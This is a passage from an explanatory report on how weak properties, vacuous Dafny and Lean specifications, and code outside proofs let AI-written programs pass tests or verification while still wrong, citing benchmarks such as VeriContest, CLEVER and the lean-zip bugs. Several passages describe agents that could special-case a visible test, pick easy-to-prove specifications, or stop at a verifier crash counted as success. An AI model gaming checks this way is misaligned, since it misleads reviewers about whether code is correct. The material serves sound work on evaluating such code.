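Once an agent uses a property to revise its code, the property is a test the agent can see, so a pass is weaker evidence that the program is correct. A property is harder to satisfy with a special case than a single example is, because the input generator can try other inputs. But the agent can still satisfy the property and leave other faults in the code.

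In Kiro's key store, for example, an agent could have made the round-trip test pass by adding a line that stores the key for `__proto__` under a different name. But ordinary JavaScript objects also inherit `constructor`, a built-in function. If a user asked for the key of a provider with that name without having saved one, a simple lookup would return the function instead of reporting that there was no key. The round-trip test would never catch this because it loads only keys that it has just saved.

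He et al. used the benchmark's hidden tests only for the final score. In one analysis on LiveCodeBench, 74.5% of the revised programs passed, 6.4% still broke a property, and 19.1% failed in some other way, such as by giving a wrong answer or running out of time.

### When the code and the property share a mistake

Suppose the model in the ball game had misread "*k* passes" as "*k* players hold the ball". Its shortcut and its simulation would both leave out the last player. With the same three players and four passes, both would give 5 as the largest total, when the right answer is 6. They would agree on every other input too, so comparing their outputs would never expose the mistake.

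We can add this to the earlier formula for false passes. Let *s* be the share of wrong programs whose mistake the property shares, and let *u* be the chance that the generated inputs miss a mistake that the property could reveal. The chance that a wrong program passes is then

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*

If *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.05, *q* is 0.24. More inputs can bring *u* close to zero, but *q* can't fall below 0.2. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the program is right by at most five, however many inputs the test tries. The 3/*n* bound doesn't change this limit, because it covers only failures of the property.

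He et al. argue that *s* should be small because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. On 100 contest problems, their version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct program for 63 and a property that told right programs from wrong ones for 87. It therefore wrote a good property for at least 24 of the 37 problems it couldn't solve, since only 13 properties were bad. After the tester discarded properties that contradicted the examples, only 7 problems lacked a good one, which raises that minimum to 30.

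This is good evidence that a model can often check code it can't write correctly itself. But contest problems describe the required behaviour precisely, so the model usually failed because the problem was hard. A short request to a coding agent leaves the model more to guess, and it may well make the same guess in the code and in the property.

### A second model

One remedy is to have a different model write the properties. He and colleagues tried several pairs on LiveCodeBench:

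| Programmer | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | The same model | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Qwen3-30B | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | The same model | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 42.7% |

Having a different model test the code helped only when that model was the stronger one. Holloway and colleagues also rotated the models that wrote the properties, and concluded that the failure rates they found didn't come from models being biased about their own code.

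These results could mean that models rarely repeat their own mistakes when they write properties, or that different models make the same mistakes, in which case having a different model write them wouldn't help. The HumanEval results give some reason to suspect the second explanation, since tests chosen to catch other models' wrong programs also caught most of GPT-4's.

### Properties from the specification

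The tester can also work from a fuller specification, without seeing the code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had two Claude models write 48 programs from short requests for small functions, such as one that reads Roman numerals. Thirty were wrong, usually because they mishandled an invalid input or an edge case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under different conditions, always without seeing the programs, because a tester that sees faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended.

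| What the tester received | Kind of tests | Wrong programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Examples | 0 of 30 |
| The request and a reminder to test edge cases | Examples | 18 of 30 |
| The request | Properties | 28 of 30 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | Examples | 27 of 30 |
| The full specification as a list | One example for each rule | 30 of 30 |

Property tests did very well even without the specification, but 2 of the 15 sets rejected a correct program. Both required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", which the specification allowed as a way to write 4. The tests written from the list contained no invented requirements.

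A wrong expectation in a test can also lead to a wrong repair. One function had to write a length of time without the units that were zero, so an hour became "1h". Testers who had seen only the request expected "1h 0m 0s", and none of the repaired programs was correct. All of them were correct when the testers had the specification.

The comparison favours the specification, because it contained rules that the programmer and the other testers had never seen. The practical lesson is that a model can't reliably guess a rule that nobody has stated. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, the tests detected only 6 of the 30 wrong programs. If a model writes the specification, as in Kiro, its misreading can also end up in both the code and the properties.

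### Reading the properties

A person who knows what the program is for can catch such a misreading in the property, which is often much shorter than the code it tests. Kiro's example is a traffic-light simulator with the property that at most one direction is green at any time. It is easy to see that this property is right, but harder to notice that it is incomplete, since a program that keeps every light red also satisfies it.

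Models often leave properties out. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram (2023) reports that GPT-4, the best of three models, produced correct tests for only 21% of the properties supported by the documentation of 40 Python functions. Current models probably do better, but a reviewer still has to compare the list of properties with the specification.

Some properties are also too long to check at a glance. To test cronie, which runs jobs at set times, Naziri and colleagues' agent wrote a 92-line model of the documented timetable format. The test found a real bug, where a job set for Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays also appeared on a Monday. But if an AI model had written cronie too, someone would have had to read those 92 lines to check that they didn't contain the same mistake as the code.

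Naziri and colleagues' low rejection rate suggests that people can judge a failure well when they have a specific input to look at. A passing property gives them no such input. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues have an agent write wrong programs that still satisfy the property, which gives people a similarly specific example to look at. For the traffic lights, the agent could write the program that never leaves red, which would show that the simulator also needs a rule about when each direction turns green.

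## Dafny proofs with weak or missing specifications

A property-based test checks a rule on a sample of inputs, while formal verification proves it for every permitted input. But a proof covers only the rule as written, and a weak rule is usually easier to prove than a strong one.

Experts have formally verified a C compiler, an operating-system kernel and cryptographic code. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified software is still rare because each project took so much expert work. Language models now write many of the proofs and sometimes the specifications.

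### Contracts and proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer gives a function a contract with two parts. A *precondition*, which starts with `requires`, limits the inputs the function may receive. A *postcondition*, which starts with `ensures`, is a condition that the result must meet. Here is the original leap-year function with a contract:

```
method IsLeap(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
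  requires year >= 1
  ensures leap ==> year % 4 == 0
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the postcondition is that if the result is true, the year divides by 4. Dafny doesn't run the function to check this. It combines the code and the contract into a formula that has to be true for every whole number:

year ≥ 1 ⇒ (year mod 4 = 0 ⇒ year mod 4 = 0)

Dafny passes the formula to a *solver*, a program that looks for a value that would make the formula false. No such value exists because the two statements in the brackets are the same, so Dafny accepts the function. Dafny has proved the postcondition for infinitely many years, but the function is still wrong for 1900.

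The full calendar rule makes a better postcondition:

```
ensures leap <==> (year % 4 == 0 &&
                   (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
```

The double arrow means "exactly when". The new formula is false for 1900, because the code returns "true" and the rule requires "false". Dafny therefore rejects the function until somebody corrects the code. (A rejection doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, because a solver can also give up on a formula that is true.)

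The weaker postcondition requires "false" for years that aren't divisible by 4 but allows either result for the rest. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and 100 of those years are divisible by 4, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions with the same 400-year cycle, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, satisfy the postcondition. Only one of them is correct, and one of the others returns "false" for every year.

An overly restrictive precondition can weaken a proof just as much. With `requires year % 100 != 0`, the original function would satisfy even the full calendar rule, because it is correct for every year not divisible by 100. If the precondition is impossible to meet, such as one requiring the year to be both above and below zero, Dafny will accept any result.

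Preconditions also make the caller responsible for avoiding bad inputs. Other Dafny code has to prove that it meets the precondition before it calls the function, but a Python program that calls the compiled version doesn't. If the function itself must reject year 0, its contract has to allow year 0 as an input and specify that the result is an error.

The earlier formula for property tests was *q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*. A proof reduces *u*, the chance that the test inputs don't expose a mistake, to zero, but it doesn't change *s*, the share of wrong programs that satisfy the property.

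### A maximum that is always zero

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that people should ask three separate questions about a verified program:

1. Does the verifier accept it?
2. Does a postcondition refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

One of their examples is a function that should return the largest number in a list. This is a simple version of it:

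```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The predicate (named condition) `MaxCorrect` accepts any result that isn't negative. For [5, 3, 7], the function returns 0 instead of 7. Since 0 ≥ 0, the postcondition holds and Dafny accepts the program. The answer to the first two questions is yes, and a reviewer who only glances at the contract will see a reassuring name.

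The predicate is too strict as well as too weak. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, so a correct function would fail this contract if the list can contain negative numbers. A better contract is:

```
requires |nums| > 0
ensures result in nums
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= result
```

The result must come from the list, which rules out 0 and 100. No number in the list may be larger than the result, which rules out 3 and 5 and leaves only 7. The precondition excludes the empty list, for which no result could satisfy the contract.

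A real implementation would loop through the list, and the solver can't check every pass individually because the list could have any length. The programmer therefore supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. Here, the invariant would be that the current result is the largest number seen so far. Dafny checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Finding such invariants is a large part of the work when a model writes a Dafny proof.

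### Where the 1.9% comes from

To see how often verified programs have a real contract, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In that pipeline, a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. They automatically checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition referred to a predicate or function from a separate specification.

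| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Of the 1,625 programs Dafny accepted on HumanEval, 94.7% had no postcondition and 3.4% had one that didn't refer to the specification. The remaining 1.9%, or about 31 programs, passed the check.

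It is tempting to conclude that about 98% of verified code is meaningless, but the study doesn't show that. The example in the pipeline's prompt had no postcondition, and Claude's programs mostly followed it. The example put the expected answers in a test routine instead, in statements like this:

```
var r := IsLeap(1900);
expect r == false;
```

Dafny assumes an `expect` statement is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs. The original leap-year function would therefore pass verification and then stop with an error at the second line. With `assert` instead of `expect`, Dafny would have had to prove the statement. Vempaty and colleagues criticize the practice of summarizing the pipeline with an acceptance rate, not the pipeline itself, which did what its designers intended.

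They point out that their check doesn't measure meaning either. The full calendar rule shown earlier would fail because it is written directly into the postcondition without a named predicate, while a predicate that accepts everything would pass. The share of HumanEval programs with any postcondition, 5.3%, is a better upper limit on the share whose contracts constrain the result, though some of those postconditions may be trivial.

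Dafny still proves that each of the other programs finishes, never divides by zero and never reads past the end of an array. It would reject the `average` function that crashes when the count is 0, unless a precondition ruled out that input. Such limited guarantees can be useful. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such a proof can rule out an attack even if it doesn't show that a library calculates the right answers.

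Of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, 92.6% passed the original tests, but only 1,270 (77.4%) passed the larger HumanEval+ suite. Dafny had accepted 1,625 of the programs, and at least 355 of those (22%) failed HumanEval+. Dafny's acceptance therefore did not establish that a program was correct.

Programs with a postcondition passed the original tests less often than programs without one (80.2% against 94.2%). Claude may have written postconditions more often for the harder tasks. Vempaty and colleagues had no controlled comparison that could rule this out, so the difference doesn't show that postconditions make code worse.

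### Proved, and failing hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline, VCG, in which separate agents plan the program, write the specification, write the code and repair the proof. VCG rejects any part whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Its Rust version requires every part of the finished program to pass both this check and Dafny verification.

On a Rust version of the MBPP benchmark, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts met that standard, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts met it, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed the hidden tests.

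Such failures could come from a specification that allows wrong answers, a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a faulty test or a program that ran out of time. Vempaty and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause, so the percentages don't measure how many specifications were wrong. A program can also be correct and pass every hidden test while its specification is too weak for the proof to establish that it is correct.

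### Testing the postcondition itself

A more direct way to find a weak postcondition is to give it inputs together with right and wrong answers and see which it accepts. No program is needed for this, because the tester supplies the answers. Here are three possible postconditions for the leap-year function:

| Year and answer | Is the answer right? | "If true, the year divides by 4" | "True exactly when the year divides by 4" | Full calendar rule |
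|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, true | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2024, false | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1900, true | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 1900, false | yes | accepts | rejects | accepts |

All three postconditions accept the right answer for 2024, so testing with it doesn't distinguish them. The weakest one also accepts the wrong answer for 2024, and a tester can discover this without knowing the rule for century years. The middle one is harder to catch. It accepts the wrong answer for 1900 and rejects the right one, but to notice this, a tester has to try 1900 and know that it wasn't a leap year.

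So negative cases matter again, this time as wrong answers that the postcondition must reject. The proof covers every permitted input, but tests of the postcondition cover only the cases somebody has tried. A postcondition used this way is a test oracle, with the usual problems.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, did this on a large scale. Their benchmark has 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification, a working program and a proof for Verus, a verifier for Rust. To produce wrong answers, they had a language model write plausible but faulty versions of each program, used a mutation tool to make small changes to the code, and altered the correct outputs directly. The problems have a median of 2,610 wrong answers and about 270 right ones.

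A tool called Post2Exe then translated 85% of the postconditions into ordinary Rust programs and ran them on the wrong answers. Most of the rest couldn't be translated, for example because they would have required checking unlimited values, and people reviewed those by hand. The process found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong answer, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications for this fault.

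One of the 60 belonged to a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and returns [−1, −1] if the number isn't there. The postcondition also accepted [−9, −8], because it had rules for −1, and apparently for real positions in the list, but didn't require each result to be one or the other. The program never returned −9, so it was correct and its proof was valid. Only checking the postcondition against a wrong answer could reveal the gap, which two extra lines fixed.

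VeriContest checks preconditions differently. It has a model try to prove that the new precondition permits exactly the inputs that the reference permits. This would catch the leap-year contract that leaves out century years, because the reference permits 1900.

Vempaty and colleagues applied all of these checks to the 1,316 LeetCode programs from VCG that had a proof and had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) met every requirement. The other 781 (59.3%) presumably failed because of their specifications, since they already had proofs and had passed the tests. Some of those specifications may be sound but were rejected because Post2Exe couldn't translate them. Even so, the result is a much stronger warning than the 14.82%.

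### Separate scores for code, specification and proof

If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it can raise a single success rate by choosing a specification that is easy to prove. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scoring code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 tasks in Lean. It runs tests on the code and checks, partly with automatic proofs, whether the specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The model writes out the proof, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step.

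One task removes the item at a given position from a list. Counting from zero, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has three rules, and the benchmark has a wrong answer for each:

| Rule | Wrong answer that breaks only this rule |
|---|---|
| The result is one item shorter | [1, 2, 4] |
| Items before the position stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| Items after it move one place to the left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

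If a model leaves out one of the rules, its specification accepts the corresponding wrong answer. Another test uses an invalid input, position 5, which the precondition has to exclude because the last item is at position 4.

On the VERINA benchmark in 2025, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a good specification for 52.3% and a valid proof for 4.9%, with one attempt at each. The proof score is out of date. Logical Intelligence (2026), which sells a coding agent, announced in May that it had scored 100% on the benchmark and said that VERINA's developers had confirmed the score.

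In VeriContest, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each task. It wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems, a good specification for 57.16% and a valid proof for 13.82%. It produced all three from the problem description alone for only 6.76%. On a sample of 200 problems, the proof score rose to 48.5% when the model could read the verifier's errors and revise its proof up to ten times.

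By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had proofs for the whole benchmark. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems at a median cost of $1.20. Asymptotic, the company behind the work, verifies code for customers and so has an interest in the result, but Lean's kernel checked every proof. Opus 5.5 also used the original verifier, Verus, to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, although those proofs were public and the model may have seen them in training.

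Experts had written or reviewed the specifications for all these proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well the method will work on their customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

### Eighty faulty references

Specifications written by experts can be wrong too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 HumanEval tasks in Lean. A model must write a specification from the task description, without seeing the reference specification, and prove that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all of these steps for 1 of the 161 tasks.

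*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested CLEVER again with three coding agents, the best of which completed 59 tasks. The agents repeatedly reported problems with the reference specifications, and they were usually right. The researchers found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

Codex with GPT-5.4 proved its programs correct for 72 of the 78 tasks with sound references (92.3%). Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded on 151 of 157 tasks (96.2%) when it worked from its own specifications. The second figure is less certain because it depends on the agents' judgement of whether their specifications were valid, though the researchers did inspect Claude's specifications.

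A common mistake was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". Suppose the leap-year rule should apply only if the year is at least 1. If the author writes that the year is at least 1 *and* the result follows the calendar, the specification is false for year 0 whatever the function returns, so even a correct function can't be proved to meet it for every input.

Impossible specifications also upset CLEVER's test of equivalence. For two specifications P and Q, the model has to prove this:

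for every program *f*: (*f* meets P on every input) ⇔ (*f* meets Q on every input)

If no program can meet either P or Q, both sides of the equivalence are false for every *f*, so the theorem is true. P and Q would count as equivalent even if P required the calendar rule and Q required "false" for every year, as long as both were impossible to meet for year 0. Claude proved two vacuous equivalences of this kind. Comparing the specifications one input at a time would prevent this, and so would requiring, for each one, a program proven to meet it.

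An impossible specification makes the proof fail, but a proof can succeed when the specification is too weak. Attempts to prove programs against the benchmark's reference specifications therefore exposed only about half of the faulty ones, and Claude Code completed proofs for 34 tasks where the benchmark was at fault. Comparing the reference with a specification an agent had written independently exposed most of the faults. A team could do the same for its own code by having two specifications written separately and investigating every difference.

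Some differences can't be resolved from the task description. For 13 of the CLEVER tasks, the reference was sound, but the agents read the description in another reasonable way, often because it was unclear about unusual inputs. Whether 1500 counts as a leap year is a similar question, and a verifier can't settle it.

Somebody who knows what the program is for has to choose the specification. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, a team agrees on the intended behaviour before an agent writes the code, and Verus then checks the proof. This is meant to spare people from reading every line of code, but how much reading it saves depends on the specification. In VeriContest, the median length is 33 lines for the code, 26 for the specification and 94 for the proof. A reviewer can leave the proof to the verifier but still has to read the specification.

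## A verified zlib and the code outside the proof

A program can fail despite a sound specification and a valid proof, because the proof may not cover all the code that runs. In 2026 this happened to a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression library. A blogger tested it and found two serious bugs, both in code outside the proofs.

### Ten agents and a round-trip theorem

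The original zlib is written in C, and the verified version, lean-zip, is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a tool for checking proofs. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten AI agents wrote the library and its proofs on their own. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), says in the slides *Lean* that the library also passed the test suite.

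One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level. If lean-zip compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it gets the original back:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem holds in only one direction, although the post calls decompression "exactly the inverse" of compression. It covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, so it doesn't establish what happens when an attacker sends a file that no compressor would produce. On its own, it is also a weak specification, as round-trip properties usually are. The library has other proofs about parts of the compression format.

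### 105 million runs

The blogger gave the code to a Claude agent and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew was verified. He also removed the links to the original C library, so only the Lean version remained.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. It built versions of the program that report memory errors and wrote 48 attack files modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it.

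Testing found no memory errors in the code written in Lean. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". This is better evidence for the language than for the theorem, because Lean manages memory automatically and normally prevents a program from reading past the end of an array. An unverified Lean program might have done as well. The theorem is about getting the right data back, and the post describes no test of that.

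The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file states the size of each item it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking whether the archive was that long. A 156-byte archive containing an item with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size first. The post describes the code under test as "purely the verified code", but the archive reader had no theorems.

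The second bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory and read files. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which can't hold 2⁶⁴ or more and start again from zero. If a program asks for the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

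The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and starts copying in the file. The runtime's own records take up the first 24 bytes, so even the first byte of the file lands outside the reserved memory. This is a *buffer overflow*, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

Only 24 sizes, from 2⁶⁴ − 24 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, make the sum wrap round like this. A tester who picked sizes at random would almost never hit one, but fuzzers often try the largest number a field can hold. Another 156-byte ZIP file triggers the overflow, because the archive reader passes the size stated in the file to the runtime without checking it.

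The overflow happens while the program is reading the file, before decompression begins, so the round-trip theorem is still true but doesn't apply to it. A size check in the archive reader would have stopped this ZIP file from triggering the bug, but other Lean programs could still trigger it. The blogger reported that the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. When he last updated the post, a fix was pending.

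### What the proof takes for granted

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that it assumes to be correct. For lean-zip's compression functions, it has several layers:

| Layer | What a user of the library has to assume |
|---|---|
| The theorem | It states what the user needs, and its definitions and axioms are sound |
| Lean's kernel | It accepts only valid proofs |
| Lean's compiler and a C compiler | The machine code does the same as the Lean functions |
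| Lean's runtime | It handles memory and files correctly |
| The operating system and processor | They run the machine code correctly |

If the kernel is faulty, the theorem may be false. A fault in the compilers, the runtime or the hardware leaves the theorem true, but the running program may behave differently from the functions in the theorem. The Ethereum Foundation gives a similar list for another Lean project, and notes that Lean's runtime belongs on it only when somebody executes a program. A mathematician who uses Lean only to check a proof doesn't need to run a compiled program.

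The table omits the archive reader because the theorem doesn't depend on it. Opening a ZIP file with lean-zip still uses the reader, so users may have to trust more code than the proof's trusted base includes.

Earlier tests of verified software found a similar pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert with Csmith, the program generator that later exposed bugs in Claude's C compiler. They found mistranslations in every other compiler they tried, but CompCert's only bugs were in the front end, which its developers hadn't yet verified, and they found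 none in the verified optimizations.

They also found that CompCert sometimes produced an instruction for the PowerPC processor containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof relied on a description of the processor that omitted this limit, so it did not rule out the invalid instruction. Another program, the assembler, rejected the instruction before it could do any harm.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) covers IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers. It reports 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the verified protocols. Some bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. One was in IronFleet's verification tools, which could treat a verifier crash as a successful check, so an agent told to work until verification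 succeeded could have stopped at the first crash.

The researchers then built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The same approach suits lean-zip, where ordinary fuzzing found both bugs in less than a day.

### When the proof checker is wrong

A proof checker has a *soundness bug* if it accepts a proof of a false statement. In the logic these tools use, anything follows from a contradiction, so one such bug can be enough to prove every statement. For example, an agent that could prove 0 = 1 could also prove that the original leap-year function returns the correct result for 1900, even though it doesn't.

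These bugs do occur. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical ones, and Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

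One defence is to check a proof with more than one kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This should work well for coding mistakes, but less well if the programmers all misunderstood the same rule. It also would not catch bugs in the runtime, because the kernels check only the proof.

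For most software, a soundness bug is probably a much smaller risk than a bad specification. Many people use and inspect the same kernel, while each new program needs its own specification. About half of the specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were faulty. Still, an agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely than a careful person to rely on a soundness bug by accident, so checking the proofs with a second kernel seems worthwhile.

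### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only on the assumption that the compiler translated the code correctly. Proving properties of the machine code directly removes that assumption, because any mistake the compiler made is already in that code. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took this approach in their October 2026 proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

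The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. Each test is a small program that passes bytes to the library. Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of them.

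According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. The other bugs included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompressor write outside its memory. A developer can confirm and fix bugs like these without trusting the proofs.

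Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib does not crash and that it conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. Unlike lean-zip's round-trip theorem, the conformance proof rules out functions that return their input unchanged.

Machine code also includes any runtime and libraries that the compiler has built into the program. A proof that lean-zip's compiled ZIP extractor never crashes on a file under 64 MB would therefore have to cover the faulty C++ runtime and a 156-byte file that triggers its overflow. The proof would fail until somebody fixed the bug or made the archive reader check the size.

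Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust Rocq, the specification and a formal description of how the processor and operating system behave. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026), whose employer Zellic sells security audits, argues that this leaves less to trust than a proof about source code does, because a processor takes less to describe than a programming language. The comparison seems right for C, whose rules are long and leave many cases undefined. But a description of a processor can be incomplete too, as CompCert's PowerPC problem showed.

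Anthropic's description covers the RISC-V processor family and single-threaded programs that contain all their libraries. The proofs don't cover problems caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded when the program starts, or faulty hardware. Leip notes, quoting Anthropic's report, that most people instead run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, separately. Their copies are different machine code, so the proofs don't directly apply to them. Arguing that the two copies should behave alike means trusting a compiler again.

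Leip's team is trying to produce proofs for the kind of program people run. It has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that includes glibc, and believes this is the first published proof of its kind. Even a function that compares two strings shows why this is hard. The RISC-V version in musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic used, has 14 instructions, while the version that glibc uses on the team's processor has 316.

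The x86 proof has its own assumptions, including that the processor matches the one in the team's test system and that the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory. The second assumption excludes many of the cases in which a program runs out of memory, as lean-zip did. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up.

Google DeepMind has applied a similar method to Signal, a private messaging application. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the instructions in a compiled ARM version of Signal's encryption library with a formal description of the processor. The proof covers only the encryption library and a little code around it. The article's conclusion that Signal is safe is therefore too strong, since an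 attacker could still exploit a bug elsewhere in the application or on the phone.

### A proof about a model of the program

Some proofs cover only a *model* of the program, a separate description in a formal language, and not its source code or machine code. Suppose an agent reads the original leap-year function and describes it in Lean, but writes the full calendar rule because most leap-year functions contain it. The agent can then write a valid proof that the Lean version returns "false" for 1900, even though the Python function still returns "true".

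*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including *race conditions*, errors that depend on which of two operations happens first.

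Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that the experiment doesn't show the remaining code is correct. A model that Claude writes from the source is Claude's interpretation of it. The model might omit what happens after an error, and every proof about it could still succeed. Their firm, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification, so it benefits if people believe this work needs experts. Their best examples, though, come from SysMoBench, a separate benchmark of models' ability to describe real systems in TLA+.

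In one of these examples, researchers asked Claude to describe the part of Etcd, a database, that uses the Raft algorithm to keep several computers in agreement. Claude's description closely matched the one in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

Another example involved ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader. When a server changes its vote, the real code replaces the old vote, but the description of the code kept every vote. A server that switched from candidate 1 to candidate 2 would therefore have votes recorded for both. A proof about elections based on this description could miss a bug in the real system or indicate one that isn't there. Across leading AI models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

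An inaccurate model can still help find bugs. If two operations can happen in the wrong order in the model, a developer can try to reproduce that in the real program. But before relying on a successful proof, the developer has to check that the model matches the program.

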